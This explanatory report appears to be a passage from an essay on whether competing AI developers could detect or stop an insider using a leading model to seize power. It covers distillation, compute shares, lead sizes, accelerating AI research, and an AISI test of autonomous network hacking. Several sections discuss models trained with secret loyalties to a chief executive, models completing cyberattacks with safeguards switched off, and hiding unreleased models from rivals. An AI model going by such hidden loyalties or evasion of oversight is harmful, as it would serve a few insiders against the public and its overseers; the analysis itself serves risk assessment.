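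Nathan Lambert, who helped train the open model Olmo 3, examined the February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange (a token is a word or piece of a word), he estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges together came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably. On the same assumption, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, so judgements made in February may underestimate the effect of distillation.

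Lambert's other reason for doubt is that the best models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error. Another model's answers, however many, can't replace those attempts. In a later essay, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert wrote that distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as advanced physics, and needs a first set of good examples before a long process of further training. Lambert also thought Claude Fable 5 came out too late for its answers to have been used to train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, two of the strongest Chinese models.

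Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. If distillation cut the computing power needed by a factor of four, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would perform as if it had two-fifths, which is a big help but still leaves it behind. Test scores alone can't show how much distillation helps because, as SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) acknowledges, they do not separate what Chinese companies copied from what their engineers achieved.

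Better evidence may come soon. In October, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could get by 90% to 99%. If those safeguards hold, other American developers match them, and Chinese models still keep pace through 2027, then distillation was never very important. The strong Chinese models released in November aren't evidence of this, because their developers could have collected the data before the safeguards took effect.

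For the argument about power grabs, the leader's ability to stop distillation matters more than how much distillation helps rivals. Distillation works only on models that the leader lets other people use. Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, probably to make copying harder, and a company that kept its best model in-house would leave competitors none of that model's outputs to train on. The sceptic most needs rivals to be close when the leader does this.

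### Computing power

Outside China, a developer with enough money can rent the same chips as its competitors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* shows that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, and Anthropic rents partly from Google, a direct rival. Most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so there is a lot that a newcomer might bid for.

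However, few companies sell computing power. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and American export controls limit what they can buy.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the most recent estimates of computing power by developer, for December 2025. They include all the computing power a developer uses for research, training and serving customers, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

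| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (earlier xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they have, so analysts estimate the number from electrical power, spending and press reports. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says the figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both parent companies use many of their chips for other things.

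These shares are uneven, but they don't look like the start of a monopoly. OpenAI's share was about one and a half times Anthropic's, and eleven months later their best public models were roughly equal. Meta's share was nearly as large as Anthropic's, but Meta was well behind. When developers' shares are within about a factor of two of each other, other factors seem to decide who leads.

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considers a gap of that size too large for copying, talent and distillation to close, and expects little narrowing between American and Chinese developers in the next two or three years. The American companies are also growing fast. OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in two years, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on more in 2026, roughly triple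 the 2025 figure. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the developer with the most chips can also run the most AI researchers.

So the near-peer rivals the sceptic can count on for the next few years are probably American companies, which share a government, a legal system and many suppliers.

### Could the market leave only one?

Training gets more expensive each year. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) lays out a scenario in which frontier training uses 2.5 times as much computing power each year while the price of computing falls by 25%. The cost of a training run then grows by a factor of 2.5 × 0.75, or about 1.9, every year, and $1.5 billion in 2026 becomes

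1.5 × 1.875⁴ ≈ $18 billion

in 2030. If a shortage of memory chips slows the fall in price to 10% a year, the figure is $38 billion. OpenAI's budget for 2026 would cover either, but few other companies have one like it.

High costs alone don't produce a monopoly. The worry is about their shape. Developing a model costs a great deal, while answering one more question costs little. If development costs *F*, each answer costs *c* and the company sells *q* answers, the average cost of an answer is

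*F* / *q* + *c*,

which falls as the company grows. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and *AI and the Economy* (2026) both expect this to concentrate the industry. In the extreme case, which economists call a natural monopoly, one company can always serve the whole market more cheaply than two.

In an appendix to their 2024 Forethought note on a single Western project, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar accept that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but see no reason why it should fall to one. If the revenue from advanced AI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two companies can each pay for development and still profit. Suppose customers pay $60 billion a year beyond the cost of answering their questions, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $18 billion a year. Three developers could then cover their costs, but four could not. Price competition would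 shrink the $60 billion, so there might be room for only two. Antitrust law is also an obstacle to a merger between the last few developers.

The cost structure may be changing too. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if developers use their extra computing power to run models for longer on each question, serving each customer costs more and small companies are at less of a disadvantage. OpenAI's spending has moved that way, with its computing power divided about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after research got the larger share in 2024.

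The market seems more likely to leave two or three frontier developers than one. That is barely enough for the sceptic's premise, because a single failure or change of strategy could remove a third of the field. SpaceX now rents part of its computing power to Anthropic and Google, and a company can stop competing at the frontier without going bankrupt if supplying its rivals is more profitable.

A market with many AI companies also won't necessarily have any that are close to the leader. In the memory-shortage scenario, open-weight models that cost about a thousandth as much to develop as frontier models handle most everyday work, and only a minority of customers pay for frontier models. Dozens of companies could sell AI in that world while one had far better models than the rest.

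### When a government steps in

Governments can change the number of rivals much faster than markets can. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not allow them back until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the resulting arrangement as licensing in practice. One of the two models, as eWeek noted, was Claude Fable 5, which had just given Anthropic the highest score on the ECI.

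The withdrawal lasted 19 days and did not break up the company, but it shows that officials can take a leading developer's best product off the market at short notice, without a new law. They could use that power to restrain an insider, or equally to drive out the competitors of a company whose leaders they favoured. Those competitors might keep their models but lose the income that pays for the next ones.

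A government could go further and centralise AI development, by which Davidson and Hadshar mean merging all the Western projects or closing all but the leading one. They tentatively oppose this, mainly because it would concentrate power. The one remaining project would have no competitors to expose its wrongdoing or push it to sell its best systems.

A single project would also be closer to the government than any one of several. A president has time for only so many companies, so the project would get more official attention, and with that more resources unrelated to AI. The project and the state would each become less able to restrain the other. That closeness may be more useful than a better model to an insider who wants control of a government.

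The paper also presents a serious case for a single Western project. One project might be easier to protect from spies, and pooling all the West's chips could increase the West's lead over China, leaving more time for caution. Yet China might respond by merging its own projects, and a big government programme might be slow. The paper lists findings that would change its conclusion, such as evidence that only a single project could be made secure, or that regulation could not restrain a race between several.

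Readers of the paper pressed some of these points in the replies. One compared building advanced AI to drawing balls from an urn in which a few are deadly. If each project independently has a 5% chance of producing a catastrophically misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues harmful aims of its own, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

for *n* projects, or 5% for one, 14% for three and 26% for six. One of the authors replied that one good project can also rescue the rest, by finding a safe method or by proving that the usual methods are dangerous. Which of them is right depends on whether defenders with good AI can contain an attacker with bad AI, and the reader thought attackers had the advantage.

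Another objection was that several projects would give a thief more chances to steal model weights. A thief who has a 50% chance of stealing them from one well-guarded project might have only a 33% chance against each of three, but a 70% chance of succeeding against at least one. These percentages are invented, so they illustrate the argument but can't settle it. The authors replied that several projects need only be secure enough, and that the US government could probably protect between two and five. Late in the discussion, a defender of the paper wrote that two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six.

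Most of these objections are about AI systems that escape control or fall into the wrong hands. They are good reasons to want fewer projects, but they don't show that a single project would be safe from its own leaders. Someone worried mainly about insiders should find the case against merging projects stronger than the paper's cautious conclusion suggests.

### The price of keeping developers level

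When rivals are close enough to check a power grab, each also has less time for safety. A developer six months ahead can stop for five to test a worrying model and still be first, but one two weeks ahead would lose its place almost at once. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run shows that a company in a close race can choose to wait if it accepts that others may pass it. Davidson and Hadshar think a pause would do the most good between the arrival of AI that equals human experts and the arrival of AI that far exceeds them.

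They suggest rules that might keep developers fairly close without relying on competition alone. A regulator could make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the leader sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the "effective compute" used for its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. This second rule would still allow a large lead. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the leader could be a year ahead, which is much further than any frontier developer appears to be now.

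Competition can also make a power grab easier to prepare. Davidson and Hadshar mention in a footnote that a chief executive in a fierce race has a ready excuse for moving fast and skipping internal checks. Those checks might have caught a secret loyalty in a model before it shipped.

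## How large a lead would be enough to overpower the others?

A lag in months says little about power until it is converted into a difference in what the models can do. The conversion is a multiplication:

capability gap = rate of progress × lag.

Strictly, the calculation should use the follower's rate of improvement, because the follower has to cover the gap. As long as all the developers improve at the same speed, using any developer's rate gives the same result.

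The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a developer four months behind the leader trails by about 5 points (14 × 4/12). If AI progressed ten times as fast and the developer were still four months behind, the gap would be about 47 points.

| Lag | Gap at 14 points a year | At twice that pace | At ten times that pace |
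|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| Two months | 2 points | 5 points | 23 points |
| Four months | 5 points | 9 points | 47 points |

Five points is less than the 8-point difference between Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor, Fable 5.2. A rival 47 points behind would be like a company today with nothing better than GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and trails Fable 5.2 by roughly that much. If every 5 points continued to double the length of task a model can finish, the leader's models could handle tasks more than 600 times as long as the rival's. Nobody knows whether that rule would hold so far up the scale, but the gap would clearly be different in kind from today's.

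### Protecting ourselves from Claude with Claude

Ajeya Cotra's essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence bases an argument about power on this multiplication, starting with defence. People will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need it to find and fix vulnerabilities as quickly as other people's AI discovers them. Auditors may need it to catch fraud that AI carries out at great speed, and police may need drones to stop assassins' drones. Eventually every country's armed forces would depend on AI to defend against everyone else's AI.

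That kind of defence works only while the defender's AI is roughly as good as the attacker's. Cotra accepts that the top companies are now within a few months of one another, but argues that a lead of a few months will mean a much larger capability gap once AI enormously speeds up AI research. A company that is slightly ahead when AI matches human researchers would then have a good chance of quickly developing superhuman AI, vastly more powerful than any competitor's. In Cotra's view, human institutions and the other companies' AI might not be an adequate defence against it, and people might have to rely entirely on that same AI to protect them from itself.

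The company could use its lead in two ways. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces, which would have no comparable supplier. If it had trained that AI to obey its chief executive, the government would be as compromised as if foreign double agents were running it. Or the company could keep the AI to itself and use it as a huge superhuman workforce to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

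Cotra says much of this depends on how quickly AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them, but she does not estimate that speed or how large a gap would overwhelm a defender. She also assumes that the lag in months stays the same while research speeds up, which is the easiest step to dispute.

Keeping several companies at the same level would be one remedy, but Cotra thinks this would be difficult to engineer and would leave each company less time for safety. The essay instead recommends two rules, with a third party to check that companies follow them. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, and train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. The sales rule would let governments and rivals use the leader's best model without developing an equal one, but it would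 help much less if the company could cut off their access when they needed it.

### Would the lag stay the same?

In a 2019 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo modeled how leads grow. Several projects make discoveries, and each chooses whether to publish a discovery for everyone to use or hoard it for itself. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most discoveries to work with, and if discoveries speed up research, it also makes new ones fastest. Its lead over the next project can grow even if the rest of the world together discovers far more. Kokotajlo was answering people who thought a winner would have to out-innovate everyone else combined.

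Kokotajlo used the history of states to estimate how large a lead would be decisive, and argued that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead at the earlier pace.

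The lower figure is close to the lag of today's best open-weight models, but it applies only at the top of the range of speeds. A four-month lead would equal 30 years of industrial progress only if progress were 90 times as fast, and a six-week lead would require it to be about 260 times as fast. Kokotajlo's own illustration overstates the leader's advantage by treating a six-month lead as worth 15 to 150 years, when half a year at 10 to 100 times the old pace is 5 to 50 years. The 30-year yardstick is also rough, because it comes from wars between countries with armies. A company has no army, though an insider who can capture a state from within doesn't need to defeat one.

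*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains a more serious mistake, which Kokotajlo noticed a few months after writing the essay. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A hoard of 100 ideas puts the leader a year ahead of a follower that gains 100 ideas a year. If the follower starts to gain 1,000 a year, the same hoard puts the leader only a tenth of a year ahead, or about five weeks.

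How the lag changes then depends on how much the projects share. Cotra's argument depends on the case in which they share nothing. Suppose, in that case, that each project's stock of ideas doubles every year and the follower is a year behind. The leader has 200 ideas today and the follower has 100. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The lead has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower still needs exactly one year to reach the leader's current level. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind the first.

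Now suppose the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources. It gains 1,000 ideas a year, of which it finds 100 itself, while the follower picks up the same 900 public ideas and finds 90 of its own. If the leader started the year 100 ideas ahead, it ends the year 110 ahead. The follower gains 990 a year, so it can cover that gap in about six weeks. The capability gap is the lag multiplied by the rate of progress, and it changes little because the lag shrinks almost as fast as progress speeds up. At 140 ECI points a year, a follower whose lag had fallen from four months to 12 days would still be only about 5 points behind.

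Automated research could make it harder for rivals to learn from the leading company. Much of what companies now learn from each other comes through people who change jobs or models that outsiders can query, and a company whose AI systems did the research in-house could limit both. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. If a secret takes three months to get out however fast research moves, then at ten times the old pace, the leader would make what used to be two and a half years of progress in that time. Training a model also takes calendar time. When a reader of the 2021 review raised the slowness of leaks, Kokotajlo agreed that it would matter but did not know whether it would outweigh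 the automatic shrinking of the lag.

Kokotajlo also thought a corporation might gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The 30% is a guess, but the leader's share of research is the right thing to measure, because a leader can keep a long lead as the world's progress speeds up only if it produces a large part of that progress.

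Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability relative to a steady trend from 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. If followers had mostly drawn on shared ideas, their lag should have shrunk. Instead, Epoch's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose from 3.5 months in October 2025 to 4 months in May 2026. This suggests that followers did not mostly draw on shared ideas, but the comparison is crude. The two studies covered different periods, and other researchers disagree about the trend, so the evidence supports little more than not counting on the lag to shrink.

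### Time or ideas?

A reader of the review asked whether the ability to overpower everyone would depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called the model "a bit janky". In the model, the lead in time decides, but the time required falls as progress speeds up. If it falls in exact proportion, the two measures give the same result, because a shorter lead at a faster pace contains the same number of ideas. The correction holds under either measure, because a leader that gets most of its ideas from public sources will never build a hoard worth 30 years of progress at the old pace.

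A company's lead in capability determines what an insider could do today that others could not prevent. Others could prevent or undo it once they reach the necessary level of capability, and how long that takes depends on the company's lead in time. An insider therefore needs a plan that the capability lead makes possible and that can succeed before others reach that level.

Breaking into computer networks might take hours or days, while building drone factories might take a year. If rivals were five weeks behind and their models were much worse, the insider could hack networks but couldn't get drones from the factories before rivals caught up. If rivals were a year behind but their models were only slightly worse, the insider would have time to build the factories, but rivals might design a good defence against the drones. Very fast AI research would therefore help most with plans that rely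 on software, persuasion and design, because it speeds up thinking more than construction.

A lead also doesn't have to cover every capability. In the same discussion, another reader distinguished a broad advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one, which is an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability. Easy discoveries come early in each field and fields open up at different times, so developers that begin with different strengths may not converge. Two companies could score the same on an overall index while one was far ahead at hacking, and that lead alone might be enough for the insider.

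Nobody has a good estimate of how large the lead would have to be. One commenter suggested as an upper bound that whoever controlled more than half of the world's economic output could probably win by brute force. The lower bound could be much lower, since the conquistadors overthrew empires with relatively small technological advantages. Both examples are about conquest, and the range between them is too wide to tell whether a lead of 10 or 50 ECI points would be enough.

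### Would automated research make progress accelerate?

Cotra's argument needs AI progress to become very fast. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine whether AI that could do all the work of AI research would make progress that fast even without more chips. They call the result a software intelligence explosion because all the improvement would come from better algorithms, data and training methods.

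Shortly after such AI exists, they argue, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would jump. Better software would then let the same chips do more research, which could keep progress accelerating. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work, which could stop the acceleration.

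Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. The same chips can then run twice as many researchers. If the next doubling needs one and a half times as much work, it takes

6 × 1.5 / 2 = 4.5 months,

the one after that takes about 3.4 months, and progress gets faster and faster. If each doubling needs two and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes 7.5 months and progress slows down.

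To judge which case is more realistic, Eth and Davidson compared the past growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Efficiency doubled about every 15 months in image recognition and every four to six months in translation. For language models, one analysis estimated that training efficiency doubled every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14, while the cost of running a model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of roughly six months for language models. Research effort, which they approximated by the number of researchers, has probably grown more slowly, so each doubling of effort has produced more than one doubling of efficiency, as in the accelerating case.

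The comparison may overstate the researchers' contribution, because their computing power was also growing, and some of the progress must have come from the extra experiments it allowed. In a software explosion, the number of researchers would rise sharply while computing power stayed the same, so they might spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. Eth and Davidson treat this as one of two major obstacles. The other is that training each new generation of models could take months. They reply that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs cheaper and quicker, and conclude that the obstacles would slow an explosion but might not prevent it. A different sort of AI might also not follow the same trend. In a survey that covered algorithms well beyond AI, nearly half of the algorithm families had hardly become more efficient over several decades.

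If the explosion did happen, even a fixed lag would be dangerous. If a follower were four months behind on the same path in the accelerating example, the leader's software would be about 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's when the leader completed its first doubling. When the leader completed its tenth, less than 17 months later, its software would be about 28 times as efficient, even though the lag would still be four months. The advantage would not last, because software must reach some limit and the follower would get there four months after the leader, but an insider would have those months to act.

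### How much has progress sped up already?

Some acceleration has begun. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and estimated, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck holding progress back.

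The estimate is uncertain. It rests on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, where scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its progress, or that the company might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Well-specified tasks are also the ones that a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

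METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes were more important in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon. So part of the feedback loop that Eth and Davidson describe seems to be running, though people are still involved.

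Doubling the pace of progress is a much smaller speed-up than the tenfold one in the example above. At the ECI's 14 points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of about 5 points. Doubling the pace would widen it to about 9 points, a little more than the improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. The gap would barely change for rivals only weeks behind.

A speed-up limited to the leader would be a bigger problem. If the leader improved by 28 points a year and a follower by 14, an initial gap of 5 points would grow to 19 after a year, and the follower would then need about 16 months to reach the level the leader had already reached. Public scores do not suggest that Anthropic has pulled ahead of its main rival in this way, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 in November. However, METR studied internal progress, and nobody has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google.

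### A lead that pays for itself

A lead can grow even if AI does not improve itself, because a company or country that is ahead can earn more from its AI and spend the money on getting further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models this for two competing economies. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time. The term refers to the capacity to dominate, whether or not anyone intends to use it.

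The model tracks the gap between the leader and the follower in four things:

- technology quality, meaning how productive each economy's AI is;
- deployment, or how widely the economy uses it;
- hardware, the chips and data centres available to run it;
- capital, which matters separately when investment is slow to respond to higher productivity.

Its core is a loop between quality and deployment. Better AI wins more use, and more use produces the data and experience that make the AI better. Write *q* for the quality gap and *d* for the deployment gap. When hardware is plentiful and any temporary head start has faded, the two gaps change each year by

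change in *q* = −*aq* + *bd*

change in *d* = *cq* − *ed*.

Here *a* is the speed at which copying and catch-up research close the quality gap, and *e* is the speed at which the follower closes the deployment gap. *b* is the strength of learning from use, and *c* is how strongly better AI increases use. When *a* and *e* are both positive, the gaps close if *ae* is greater than *bc*, but even a small lead grows without limit if *bc* is greater than *ae*. An intelligence explosion would make *a* negative, because the leader's better AI would help it build even better AI. The gaps would then grow even without learning from use.

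Crossing the threshold for permanent divergence doesn't mean that anybody will be overpowered soon. A follower could have decades to change the parameters. Sytsma gives 0.14 as an example of *a*, which would halve the quality gap about every five years. Suppose *e* is also 0.14, so that *ae* is about 0.020. If *b* and *c* are both 0.10, *bc* is 0.010 and the economies converge. If both are 0.15, *bc* is about 0.023 and the economies diverge, but the gap grows by only about 1% a year and would take some 70 years to double. For it to double in one year, *b* and *c* would have to be about 0.83.

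A shortage of chips makes the outcome less predictable. At first it holds the leader back, because the leader can't deploy as much AI as it wants. But a richer leader can buy more chips, run more AI on them, learn from the experience and become richer still. If this loop is strong enough, the follower can't afford the chips it needs to catch up. When chips are plentiful, slow investment delays any divergence between the two but doesn't determine whether it happens.

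Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with wide ranges of values because nobody knows the true ones. Some simulations returned to balance, while in others a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. Followers did much better when they acted while the gap was small. Late action could still delay or prevent a lead that depended on sales and investment, but it had little effect on one driven by an intelligence explosion.

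These results are about whole economies, and they assume that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it. Companies have similar feedback loops, since revenue pays for chips and customers' use helps improve the product. But an insider who kept the best model for a few people would give up the revenue and customer data that drive these loops. Secrecy would hurt the leader less once its AI was doing the research, because the AI could then help improve its successors without customers.

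### What eight weeks bought in a hacking test

A recent experiment gives some idea of how much difference a few months of progress can make. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the hardest simulated network AISI has built, which imitates that of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI put a weak route in its earlier networks for models to find, but planted none in this one. Each model had to discover a way in and carry out the whole attack without human help.

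In the hardest cyber test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an equipment fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not previously seen models do in its simulated networks.

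GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got through, was released to the public eight weeks before GPT-6 Astra, which always did. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June, and the public release followed on 9 July, the date given in Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, according to Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November.

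A model can go from usually failing a long task to usually completing it without a huge improvement in the underlying skill. Suppose an attack needs 30 steps in a row, with no second chances. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 4% of attempts, since 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 74% of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a gap of a few points on a general index could decide whether a particular attack works.

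The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They still had no login details, but they effectively started like an intruder who already had a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. It also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. "Never" and "always" therefore describe only these attempts, and the real difference between the models may be smaller.

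AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. They are more relevant to an insider, who may be able to use a model without its safeguards.

The experiment also doesn't show that OpenAI could have overpowered Anthropic in September. AISI tested only OpenAI's models, and Claude Opus 5.5 was level with GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's scale for hacking skills by October. The result is more worrying for a government or company that has only a model from a few months earlier. Even then, the comparison is indirect, because the older model attacked the network rather than defending it. A defender knows its own systems, can repair them in advance and can shut them down. AISI plans to test other developers' models on Zero Energy, and to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that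 start with a foothold in it. It would also have to test the older model defending the network against the newer one to learn whether a rival a few months behind could hold out.

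## Would rivals notice a power grab in preparation?

A rival has to know about a power grab before it can try to stop it. It might discover that the leading company has a much stronger model than the one it sells, that an insider is misusing that model, or that an attempt has begun. A rival could know that a competitor has better AI without knowing that the competitor's chief executive is using it to plan a coup.

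Competitors learn about one another in six main ways, and most of these reveal more about models than about the people using them.

| Channel | A much stronger model | Misuse by an insider | An attempt under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models and test scores | Only after release | No | No |
| Job moves and gossip | Often | Rarely | Probably too slow |
| Data centres and chip orders | Hints | No | Only if it needs large factories |
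| Probing a competitor's public models | Only after release | Only if built into the product | Rarely |
| Leaks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they come in time |
| Outside evaluators | Yes, with enough access | Only if they can see what insiders do | Only if they can see what insiders do |

### What competitors can see from outside

Published test scores are the easiest evidence to get, but they can mislead even about capability. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared Anthropic's progress with and without its internal models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) From the public models alone, one could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos, but the internal models' scores ruled that out. Companies sometimes announce what an unreleased model has done, as OpenAI did with its Navier–Stokes proof,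 but an insider with something to hide would not.

Staff who change jobs bring news as well as methods, and job candidates bring some news even if they never join. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) adds that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other company a false impression. Whether accurate or not, this is news about a company's reputation, and an insider's private instructions to a model are much less likely to come up in a job interview.

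Data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders can't see what the chips inside are doing. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power has a range nearly a million H100 equivalents wide. An insider who diverted 50,000 H100 equivalents to a private project would be using about 3% of the central estimate, far too little for anyone to spot from power bills and press reports. Physical evidence would be more useful for detecting a plan like the one in Forethought's scenario, since factories for robots and drones need land, electricity and suppliers.

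Competitors can also question the leader's public models as much as they like. This might expose a hidden loyalty in those models, though such loyalties can be very hard to find. It reveals nothing about a model the company hasn't released.

A leak can expose any part of a plot because it comes from someone who witnessed it. The employees who described their companies' unreleased models to Axios in November revealed to every competitor that those models existed and that some staff were frightened of them. They did not report any misuse of the models, and there may have been none.

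### Expertise and motive

Rivals may still be better than governments or journalists at detecting a power grab in preparation. They train similar models on similar chips, so they know what a sudden improvement would require and can tell a real advance from a boast, whereas a journalist may not understand the evidence. They also gain customers and staff if they expose a competitor's wrongdoing, whereas an official may depend on that company for software.

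The distillation dispute shows that AI developers can sometimes detect a rival's misconduct. Anthropic traced fraudulent accounts to particular Chinese developers and publicly accused them. But Anthropic had the records because the accounts were using its own service. A competitor would have no such records of a plot that stayed on the leading company's computers.

The Manhattan Project offers some support for the sceptic too. Its leaders hid the atomic bomb from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut off the money, but they failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. In that case a determined rival knew more than the legislature that was supposed to be in charge. However, the rival was a state with spies, and an American company that placed spies in another would risk prosecution.

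Expertise did not help much in judging how fast Anthropic was moving. According to Mowshowitz, before METR's staff examined the company from inside, they had not expected AI to be speeding up research substantially, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR eventually estimated about two times. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people at the companies had been saying publicly that AI was speeding up their work. Following such statements is an easy way to learn how fast a company is moving, but it works only while insiders want to talk.

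A competitor also has to tell a plot from ordinary business. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone at the leading company is preparing a power grab. Unusual secrecy about a new model would accompany 90% of such plots, but also 30% of perfectly innocent periods. A competitor that noticed the secrecy should then put the chance of a plot at

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 3%.

This is three times the original figure and still far too low to justify an accusation. If the competitor made one, officials would have good reason to discount it, because competitors' motive for watching each other also makes them likely to exaggerate.

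### How an insider could keep a model secret

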